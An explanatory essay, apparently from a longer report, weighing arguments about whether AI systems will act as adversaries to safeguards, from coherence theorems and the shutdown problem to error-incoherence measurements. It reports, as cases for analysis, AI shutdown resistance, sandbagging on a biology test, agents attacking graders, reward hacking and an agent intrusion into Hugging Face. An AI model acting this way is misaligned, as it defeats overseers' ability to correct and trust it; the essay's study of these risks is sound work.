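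A gap seems to leave an agent open to exploitation. The owner of the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose the dollar. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The owner could still take the album, but would then refuse to swap it for the egg alone. If an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from them, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences.

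This matters for safeguards because an agent with a gap in its preferences between being shut down and carrying on might have no reason to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a later theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or change the chance that someone presses it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop it from being pressed. Thorstad thinks preferences can be more flexible than this suggests. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

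In the long argument that followed Thornley's essay, one commenter thought his definition of a coherence theorem was odd, and proved a small theorem showing that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that the result falls well short of expected utility maximization. They agreed on the point that matters most for near-term AI, which is that coherence theorems can't show on their own that AI is dangerous, because that also requires showing that the AI will be goal-directed. The commenter thought there were other plausible arguments that it will be.

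*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, is a more ambitious reply. They imagine choosing a pizza together, each with a veto. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Wentworth would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair's preferences have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. But they can agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the probabilities set so that their chance of anchovy stays the same and some of their chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and so to become a utility maximiser.

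They acknowledge several weaknesses. The two diners must expect the same offers, and in the basic version they are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. The argument also applies only to a system that can bind its own future choices. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has few ways to bind them, though its developer can do so through training.

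Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directedness. That pressure can meet resistance because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, maximising expected utility takes a great deal of computation, often more than the benefit justifies. The paper also argues that we can infer little from coherence alone about which goals an AI will have.

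Thornley's criticism removes a supposed proof that capable AI must become a single-minded maximiser, but it doesn't show that AI won't become one. He later allowed that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can, without a good understanding of it, might well end up with something close to a maximiser. Models could also become more coherent simply because of how developers train them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Researchers have directly measured a separate property, whether models err in a consistent direction when they fail at a task.

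### Plots and roles

Archer and Suhendra think the fear of rogue AI contradicts itself. The feared machine has general intelligence, yet it carries out an instruction so literally that it ruins the world. In their view, a general intelligence would notice that the plan had become absurd and reconsider what the instruction meant. When a project keeps going wrong, people can ask whether they have only hit technical obstacles or whether the plan was bad, and by answering they make the plan their own.

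Archer and Suhendra argue that language models can't do this, which is why they call the models "plot extenders". A model has learned a huge number of patterns from human writing and continues whichever one its context has begun. If someone fills the context with the elements of a blackmail story, the model may write the blackmail. They also argue that tools, a robot body or the ability to learn from results wouldn't change this, because a system can take in any amount of new information without questioning the plan that the information bears on.

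Their claim is hard to test. When an agent abandons a failing approach or asks its user what a request meant, it appears to be questioning the plan, but Archer and Suhendra could reply that doing so was just the next step in the plot. Their distinction also concerns responsibility more than danger. A system that can't step back from a harmful plan lacks the chance a person has to reconsider and drop it.

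Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds take a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part, and illustrate the idea with a game of twenty questions. A player asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it and finally asks what it was. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, because no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a model's character is similarly unfixed, with many possible characters fitting the conversation at any point.

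On this account, a chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off is playing a role it learned from human writing, where many characters want to live. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise treats stories about AI with a will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.

But Shanahan and colleagues did not find this very comforting. A chatbot that has access to tools such as email and plays a character fighting for its life could do as much harm as a person who really was in danger. Roles can also be stable. Developers train a model to play much the same assistant in every conversation, so any faults in that character will recur. Similarly, two actors who play Iago in different theatres both scheme against Othello, although they have never met and have nothing against him.

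The role-play account does give a reason to doubt that a model's goals persist over the long term. A change of context can change the character the model plays, which may be why Claude 3.7 dropped its plan to fail the biology test. Defenders can sometimes use this, for instance by starting a fresh session before each stage of a sensitive job, but attackers can also use it by writing a context that leads the model to play a villain.

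### Services, markets and bureaucracies

The AI researcher Eric Drexler also questioned the assumption of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could come to exceed people at every kind of task without anyone building one superintelligent agent. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which takes on a bounded task and delivers a result using limited time and resources. A city planning a bridge might use one service to propose designs, another to estimate their cost and a third to look for ways they could fail, and engineers would choose among the designs. AI itself could improve through services that help people develop other services, without any machine needing to rewrite itself.

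Drexler knew that people could build agents with broad, long-term goals. He thought they would rarely need to, and that a world already equipped with many AI services would be better able to deal with such agents. He also thought developers could keep AI systems from colluding by giving them different training and knowledge.

The industry has only partly followed Drexler's picture. Companies sell AI largely by the task, and most tasks end. But a few general-purpose models now do work that he divided among many specialised services. If copies of one model design a bridge, price it and check it for faults, they may share a blind spot or a tendency to approve each other's work. They don't need to communicate to do this, just as Volkswagen's cars didn't, although some AI agents have communicated with one another.

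Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell, a political scientist, compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which also turn scattered human knowledge into simplified forms that people can use. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model does something similar with written culture. If that is what a model is, it makes about as little sense to attribute goals to it as to a price.

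Farrell doesn't intend his comparison to be reassuring. He quotes a 2010 essay by Shalizi, which says markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sound too human. People have spent two centuries building laws and institutions to restrain these systems, though none of them has a self. Some of those laws have to anticipate evasion. When a government taxes one kind of transaction, business tends to move to another, whether or not anyone coordinates the move. But in a market, the people doing the evading have plans of their own, and part of the dispute over AI is whether anything in a language model does too.

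Markets also provide a check on Wentworth and Lorell's argument. If groups of agents tended strongly to bargain their way into becoming one agent, the world's markets should have done so long ago. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximiser. The lack of a merger suggests that the obstacles are large. Copies of one AI model might face smaller obstacles, since they start with the same training and so probably have more similar preferences than strangers in a market.

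### What a chess engine shows about having no self

Even if the sceptics are right that a language model has no self and no aims of its own, that would not by itself make it safe to ignore the model's replies to people's defences. A chess engine has no self, no grudge against its opponent and no idea that a match is taking place. But a player who leaves a queen undefended will lose it, and a player who sets a trap has to assume that the engine will detect it. The sensible way to play is to choose the move that leaves you best off after the engine's strongest reply, as you would against a human grandmaster.

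A chess engine is dangerous to its opponent because it searches possible replies and picks those that help its side. An AI system poses the same difficulty for a safeguard if it responds to each barrier by looking for a way around it.

Archer and Suhendra use chess engines to make the opposite point. They write that an engine's competence covers a closed world, where the designers have fixed the goal in advance and every situation is a legal position. A language model works in the open world, where nobody has defined winning for it and its context can give it different aims at different times. The engine is also harmless outside its world, since it won't bribe the arbiter or object when its owner turns it off between games.

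This reply works well against the picture of an AI that pursues a secret aim for years, but it is weaker for the jobs that agents now do. A chess engine's goal has to last only as long as the game, and an agent's goal has to last only as long as the task. Within a task, developers often supply the fixed goal and score that the open world lacks, as in a programming exercise with an automatic grader. In those respects the exercise resembles chess. But the rules of chess limit the engine to legal moves, while an agent with a command line can try moves that the designers of the exercise never thought of, including an attack on the grader. This combination of a fixed goal and open-ended actions is arguably the worst one for a defender.

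The safeguards at risk therefore depend on how long the task is. An agent that keeps one aim for a few hours could break out of a test environment or hide a mistake from a reviewer. It could not carry out a plan that takes months unless it left notes for later sessions, or unless other copies arrived at the same plan independently.

### Goals that customers pay for

Developers can change what a language model is like by training it further after it has learned to predict text. Tarsney agrees that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but he expects people to choose increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans can replace human labour and is therefore worth a lot of money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose case for existential risk Thorstad analyses, also takes as a premise that there are strong incentives to build powerful agents.

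A customer who uses an agent for a day's programming wants it to cope with a missing file, a failed test or a misleading error message. A developer who rewards finished tasks will tend to produce models that keep going and look for another route when the first is blocked. Such training doesn't automatically teach a model to tell accidental obstacles from safeguards, so a model rewarded only for finishing may treat a denied permission much like a missing file. This argument doesn't depend on any theorem about coherence.

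Training can also produce a goal other than the intended one. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. In another case, a developer rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and the agent put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad doubts that such cases are good evidence about language models, which have learned from text on almost every subject and understand instructions far better than those simple agents did. He discusses Stuart Russell's story of a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the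 model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do after hours of work on a task, when the forbidden step is available and nobody is asking about it.

Archer and Suhendra can also answer that training on long tasks gives a model longer plots to extend without making any of them its own. Someone who shares Drexler's view can add that a long task is still bounded. A customer who wants a program finished by Friday has no use for an agent that keeps improving it forever, so the market rewards persistence only up to a point.

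That last answer seems the strongest, because it predicts what companies will want to build. But it depends on developers teaching agents to stop as effectively as they teach them to continue, and the two may conflict. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that the proposed technical methods for keeping agents willing to shut down carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents worse at their work. A company that uses these methods may lose customers to one that doesn't.

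## The case for building safeguards before AI can act as an adversary

The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to start within 2 to 10 years. The small nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. If recursive self-improvement does start, earlier agents' failures to keep track of their aims or recover from errors will be very weak evidence about the agents people then have to control.

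The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes the companies' programmers twice as fast. He expects the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months, and thinks the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the gain a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

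His starting figure is uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, although it thought its method tended to underestimate it. Starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by about a year. A doubling time of ten months would delay it further, to early 2030.

These dates assume that the trend continues and that nobody deliberately slows it. The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved later, from 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then reported that his date for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding is also not the same as automated research, and Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that AI can do open-ended research. The forecasts are good evidence that the loop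 could start within a few years, but much weaker evidence that it will.

### Fast adopters and capable opponents

Narayanan and Kapoor drew much of their evidence for slow adoption from hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis warning tool had to approve it, pay for it and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its example of an incautious company is xAI, which released an update that led its chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it.

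The figures for doctors don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do, so the chatbot has gained influence but little power. The group's stronger argument is that the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for a hospital board or a customer.

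The AI Futures Project also disputes that learning from the real world has to be slow. Driverless cars took two decades to develop, but some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently those systems learned from data. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners perform complicated steering movements that nobody has explained to them. The beginners may be relying on evolved abilities that an AI might have to learn slowly. But the group's argument requires only that future systems could learn faster than present ones, and the objection doesn't weaken that claim.

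The two sides are closer on control than they seem. The AI Futures Project thinks access limits and monitoring are extremely useful while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find something better. But it doubts they will work against a much more capable system, and borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all attackers into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but Israel's intelligence service will find another way in. The group argues that organisations facing opponents like that also put great effort into making sure their own agents aren't working for the enemy, and it sees alignment as the equivalent for AI.

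Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also apply the principle of least privilege by restricting what each officer can see. They do this because vetting sometimes fails. The comparison therefore supports adding alignment to control rather than relying on alignment alone.

The group also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "speculative" risk. It cites an essay from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation relied on unproven assumptions. The group says that people who waited for proof waited too long. It anticipates the objection that it has picked a scare that came true, unlike the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and answers that deep uncertainty does not justify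 acting as if you were sure of being safe.

That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how much to do. The group lists four problems that people now wish they had tackled decades ago: climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage. In each case, people could measure the problem while they put off fixing it. Preparing for an adversary that doesn't exist yet is harder to justify, and the case for it needs arguments that don't depend on hindsight.

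### Failures that leave no second attempt

One such argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. As *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, their thesis is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasoning about safeguards can be separated from that conclusion:

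1. Above some level of capability, an AI that turned against people could prevent them from correcting it.
2. Nobody can safely test a safeguard at that level, so the evidence for it has to come from weaker systems.
3. Weaker systems are different in a way that matters, because an AI that would lose a confrontation has a reason to behave well.
4. The safeguards therefore have to exist, and work, the first time an AI is strong enough to win.

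Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the argument with space probes. Viking 1 had been operating on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and nobody regained contact with it. Mars Observer, launched in September 1992, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well and had experience with earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not fully reproduce eleven months in space.

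The Viking case is more useful for AI because the means of repair failed. An agent that can edit its own permissions or switch off its own monitoring creates the same weakness, whether it does so by accident or on purpose.

For the third premise, Yudkowsky compares the problem to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The same person might repay the ten dollars and steal the billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

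The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the idea of a single critical moment. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. He thinks any tendency to pursue hidden aims would cause failures of growing size well before a model could kill everyone. He finds it very unlikely that a model would hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, or that it would wait so that a model several generations later could act. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there may be a first critical try but expects people to learn a lot from trial and error before it.

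Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between a failure you can study and a failure that kills you. Another participant made the problem more precise by supposing that models can reliably hide their intentions above capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study deceptive models only below X, where they hide their intentions badly, and would have to hope that the lessons still applied at Y.

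How worrying that is depends on how far apart X and Y are and how much carries over from one to the other. Neither Yudkowsky's probes nor Barak's expectation of steady progress settles either question. Barak also concedes that people might explain away the early failures. Humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

For near-term AI, the first premise is false or nearly so. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could stop them, study what had happened and change the controls. The argument therefore supports developing and testing safeguards for later systems now, while failures are survivable, but it gives no reason to think that an agent now in use could cause irrecoverable harm.

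### When trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a final catastrophe. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this method works for AI, people will probably be fine, so efforts to reduce the risk should focus on the cases where it doesn't work.

In one such case, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers has much the same effect. It fixes some faults, but it also rewards the model for errors that raters systematically overlook.

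People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, check that it works and publish the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. In other cases, the feedback takes too long. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test could have revealed its effects on people over decades.

These examples don't all support the same safeguards. The leaded petrol case involved no adversary, and governments banned the fuel only after enormous harm, so it supports long-term monitoring. The dashboard is much closer to the problem of an adversary, because checking changed what the checker could see. A laboratory that trains away every deceptive answer it detects may end up with a model whose remaining deception is harder to detect, even if the model never planned anything.

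Wentworth's advice also assumes that people will fix the problems that ordinary fixes can solve. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had to withdraw a similar assumption about AI companies. If an entire safety budget went to exotic problems, routine ones could be neglected.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects. By the time they know the effects, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of early safeguards conclude that a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will have to act when the technology is hardest to change.

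A hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule surgeries could find safeguards harder to add over time. In the first month, managers could easily insist on a switch that returns the work to human staff. Five years later, the human schedulers may have left and other software may depend on the agent, so an inspector who wanted it turned off for a week would have to cancel surgeries.

The same two premises also support the opposite conclusion, that early rules will be badly informed. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge himself recommended choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than early guesses.

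*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests a way to do that. Controlling a risk requires knowing which interventions would help and being able to carry them out, which takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can build much of this capability before it has the knowledge. For example, it can hire people who understand AI models and give them a legal right to inspect data centres without a theory of what goals AI systems will have.

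Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a related case for preserving a government's options before transformative AI arrives. They assume such AI is possible and leave others to defend that assumption. Preserving options fits the dilemma better than writing detailed rules because it addresses both ignorance and entrenchment. But it helps only if someone uses those options in time.

### Adding security afterwards

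The early internet shows what can happen when designers assume that everyone is friendly. In 1982 engineers published the standard for sending email that most of the world still builds on. At the time, the network connected a few hundred computers, mostly at universities, companies and military sites whose operators trusted one another. The standard let a sender put any address in the "from" line, and the receiving computer had no way to check it.

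Serious repairs began more than twenty years later. A standard from 2006 let a domain's owner list which computers could send mail in its name, and one from 2007 added a digital signature. In 2015 a third standard let the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that failed these checks. Many owners didn't adopt them, so in February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require all three from anyone sending mail in bulk. These standards make it much harder to forge a bank's exact address, but they don't stop a criminal who registers a similar-looking address or takes over a real account.

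The system that directs traffic between networks has a similar history. Engineers designed it in 1989 so that networks would accept, without checking, one another's announcements about which addresses they could reach. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan, and its announcement spread and cut off YouTube for much of the world for about two hours. Network operators have since adopted signed records that show who may announce which addresses, but the records didn't cover half of all routes until about 2024. They also verify only where a route ends, not the path to it.

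Both systems were hard to repair because receivers couldn't reject every unsigned message while most honest senders still didn't sign, and senders gained little from signing while receivers accepted everything. AI agents that exchange messages and share credentials could create the same problem. If thousands of companies connect their agents before anyone agrees on how an agent should identify itself, they will have to keep accepting agents that ignore any later standard.

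The internet is a mixed precedent, though. The engineers of 1982 may well have been right to keep email simple, because strong authentication would have been expensive and might have stopped it from spreading. Spam filters and fraud departments dealt with most of the damage, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The history supports the claim that adding security late is expensive and gives only partial protection, but it includes no failure from which the internet could not recover. The easiest lesson to apply is to design systems so that security can be added when it is needed.

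### How little the case requires

None of these arguments includes the claim that present AI systems are adversaries. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* team, who are among the people who fear AI most, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They defined strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that things would not be normal at all if anyone developed and deployed such systems within a decade.

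Building safeguards early is justified if there is a realistic chance that later systems will behave like adversaries, and if people can't improvise some of the safeguards when that happens. The second condition is easier to check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) examines plans for federal AI rules in the United States and finds that they rely on evaluation methods, ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors, none of which exist. It expects these to take several years to build, and warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal substitutes are ready, leaving a gap.

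OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges early signs of recursive self-improvement and says that existing institutions are not equipped for the challenges it will create. OpenAI has a stake in the rules but no evident reason to exaggerate how unprepared its regulators are for its products.

Other safeguards can wait because they take little time to set up. A company can cut an agent's access to its payment system in an afternoon, so it would gain little by planning that years ahead. The case for early work is therefore strongest for trained inspectors, tested methods, legal powers and technical standards, and much weaker for settings that an administrator can change. Whether the work would finish in time depends on how much warning people get.

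### Preparing for an opponent nobody has met

The main objection is that safeguards designed against an unseen opponent will fit the wrong one. Yudkowsky's own essay includes a good example, though he uses it to show that a country may get only one chance. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, eleven years before the German invasion, and its forts would have worked very well in the First World War. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell.

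France had started early, spent heavily and learned from experience, but it had prepared for an opponent that no longer existed. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake. In 2015 a researcher might have prepared for a single machine that maximised one score, and that work would have been little use against thousands of language-model agents that share a blind spot. Defences against today's agents could become just as outdated. The objection also supports Andrew Ng's old complaint about working on problems so far in the future.

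Advocates of early safeguards reply that some requirements are the same for every opponent. An inspector should be independent of the organisation under inspection and have access to the system itself, since a summary may leave out the problem. Somebody must also have the authority to stop the work if the inspector finds a problem. A dishonest clerk, a careless software company and a scheming AI would each be harder to catch without these three conditions.

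The history of the Maginot Line gives the reply some support. According to Yudkowsky, French war games had suggested that Germany might get through the Ardennes, but the leadership ignored the results. An independent reviewer with the power to force a change of plan could have acted on those results when they came in, without having predicted the German route in 1929.

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team endorse part of this in their joint statement. They want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems during training and at the end of it, and they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives more detail on the authority to halt development. It proposes risk thresholds at which development must stop, emergency pauses that technical staff or managers can start, and a board empowered by Congress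 to block the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions. Letting staff start a pause is sensible because the people who first notice a problem are often not in charge.

The reply works for institutions but not for the techniques they use. An independent inspector with full access can still run a test that the model recognises, and predicting which tests a model will recognise requires knowledge of that model. The inspectors' own AI tools also have to be independent, since copies of one model may share a blind spot. A board with the authority to order a laboratory to shut down a model may still be unable to stop it if the model has already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

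More specific plans are more open to the objection. On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project released a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation and supposes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's core as a verified agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would ban rapid self-improvement through automated research, publish what the largest training centres do, let several countries reach similar capabilities, and arrange for new computing power to be destroyed if the agreement collapsed.

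If the danger came from somewhere other than automated research in large data centres, the prohibition would target the wrong source, and the world would have given up years of benefits. Publishing what happens in training centres would help against a much wider range of dangers, including ordinary negligence, and would give inspectors a better idea of which adversary they were preparing for.

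## Do AI failures follow a consistent goal? The measurements

Measuring how current models fail can help show what kind of adversary to prepare for, if any. If a model fails in a different way each time, random audits and repeated checks should catch much of the harm, because the failures don't systematically avoid them. But if its failures keep tending toward the same outcome, the model may be pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

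### The hot mess theory

Much of this work goes back to an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later moved to Anthropic. He noticed that the usual story about misaligned superintelligence assumes a machine that is both extremely capable and "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted that these traits go together. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and keep changing their minds about what they want. He proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

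To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six different people sorted them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among AI models, living creatures and organisations alike, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent.

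The sorters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. This may be partly because they were told to consider both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. The two can differ, since a large company can pursue dozens of goals and still pursue each of them well. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may judge behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have reasons that are harder to follow.

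He also noted that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. He treated effectiveness as roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness grows fivefold.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics:

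error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias. A scale whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. Hägele and colleagues then defined

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

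Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question, changing the random seed each time. On the multiple-choice benchmarks they also varied the sample questions that came before the real one. They used five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions;
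- MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair;
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to a shutdown;
- a synthetic task, where small models learned to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. By December 2026 Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's was GPT-6.2 Astra, so the measurements describe systems several generations old.

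### Length, size and averaging

The most robust finding is that models' errors were less consistent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and they found this pattern in every task and every frontier model they measured.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. On SWE-bench, errors were also less consistent in attempts with more actions.

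Setting a larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, did not have this effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model backtrack and correct itself.

The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The results were clearer on the synthetic task, where bias fell faster than variance as models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Those models learned where the bottom of the bowl was faster than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues also counted the 2023 survey as evidence that more intelligent systems are less coherent. But the only two settings with a clear trend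 are a toy task and a small opinion survey, and neither measures a full-sized language model.

Averaging several answers (ensembling) made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 0.23.

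Averaging several runs works for exam questions but not for many of the jobs that agents do. If an agent deletes a database in one run, averaging that run with nine others in which it left the database alone won't undo the deletion.

Combining a model's answers can also make a system choose a harmful option more consistently than the model does alone. If a model picks the harmful option in 60% of independent attempts, a majority vote among 101 attempts will pick it about 98% of the time.

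### Why a rare harm scores as incoherent

A task with only two outcomes shows what the measure does and doesn't capture. Suppose a model passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average score is p. The bias is then 1 − p, and the variance of a pass/fail outcome is p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

which is simply the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this error leaves p. On a single pass/fail task, then, error-incoherence is the same number as the success rate.

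| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

A model that does harm in 1 run out of 1,000 therefore scores 0.999, almost the maximum. If its users run it a million times, it will do harm about 1,000 times. A developer who tested it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, yet Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent models to cause few surprises because their faults would be obvious at every stage of development.

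The score also doesn't show whether those 1,000 harmful runs have anything in common. They could be unrelated accidents or 1,000 attempts to steal the same password. The calculation records only that each run failed, so someone would have to read what the model did to find out whether it was pursuing a goal.

The measure is more informative across a set of tasks. For example, two models might each pass half of their attempts. If one passes the same half of the tasks every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other passes each task half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5. A high score across many tasks means most failures happen on tasks the model sometimes passes.

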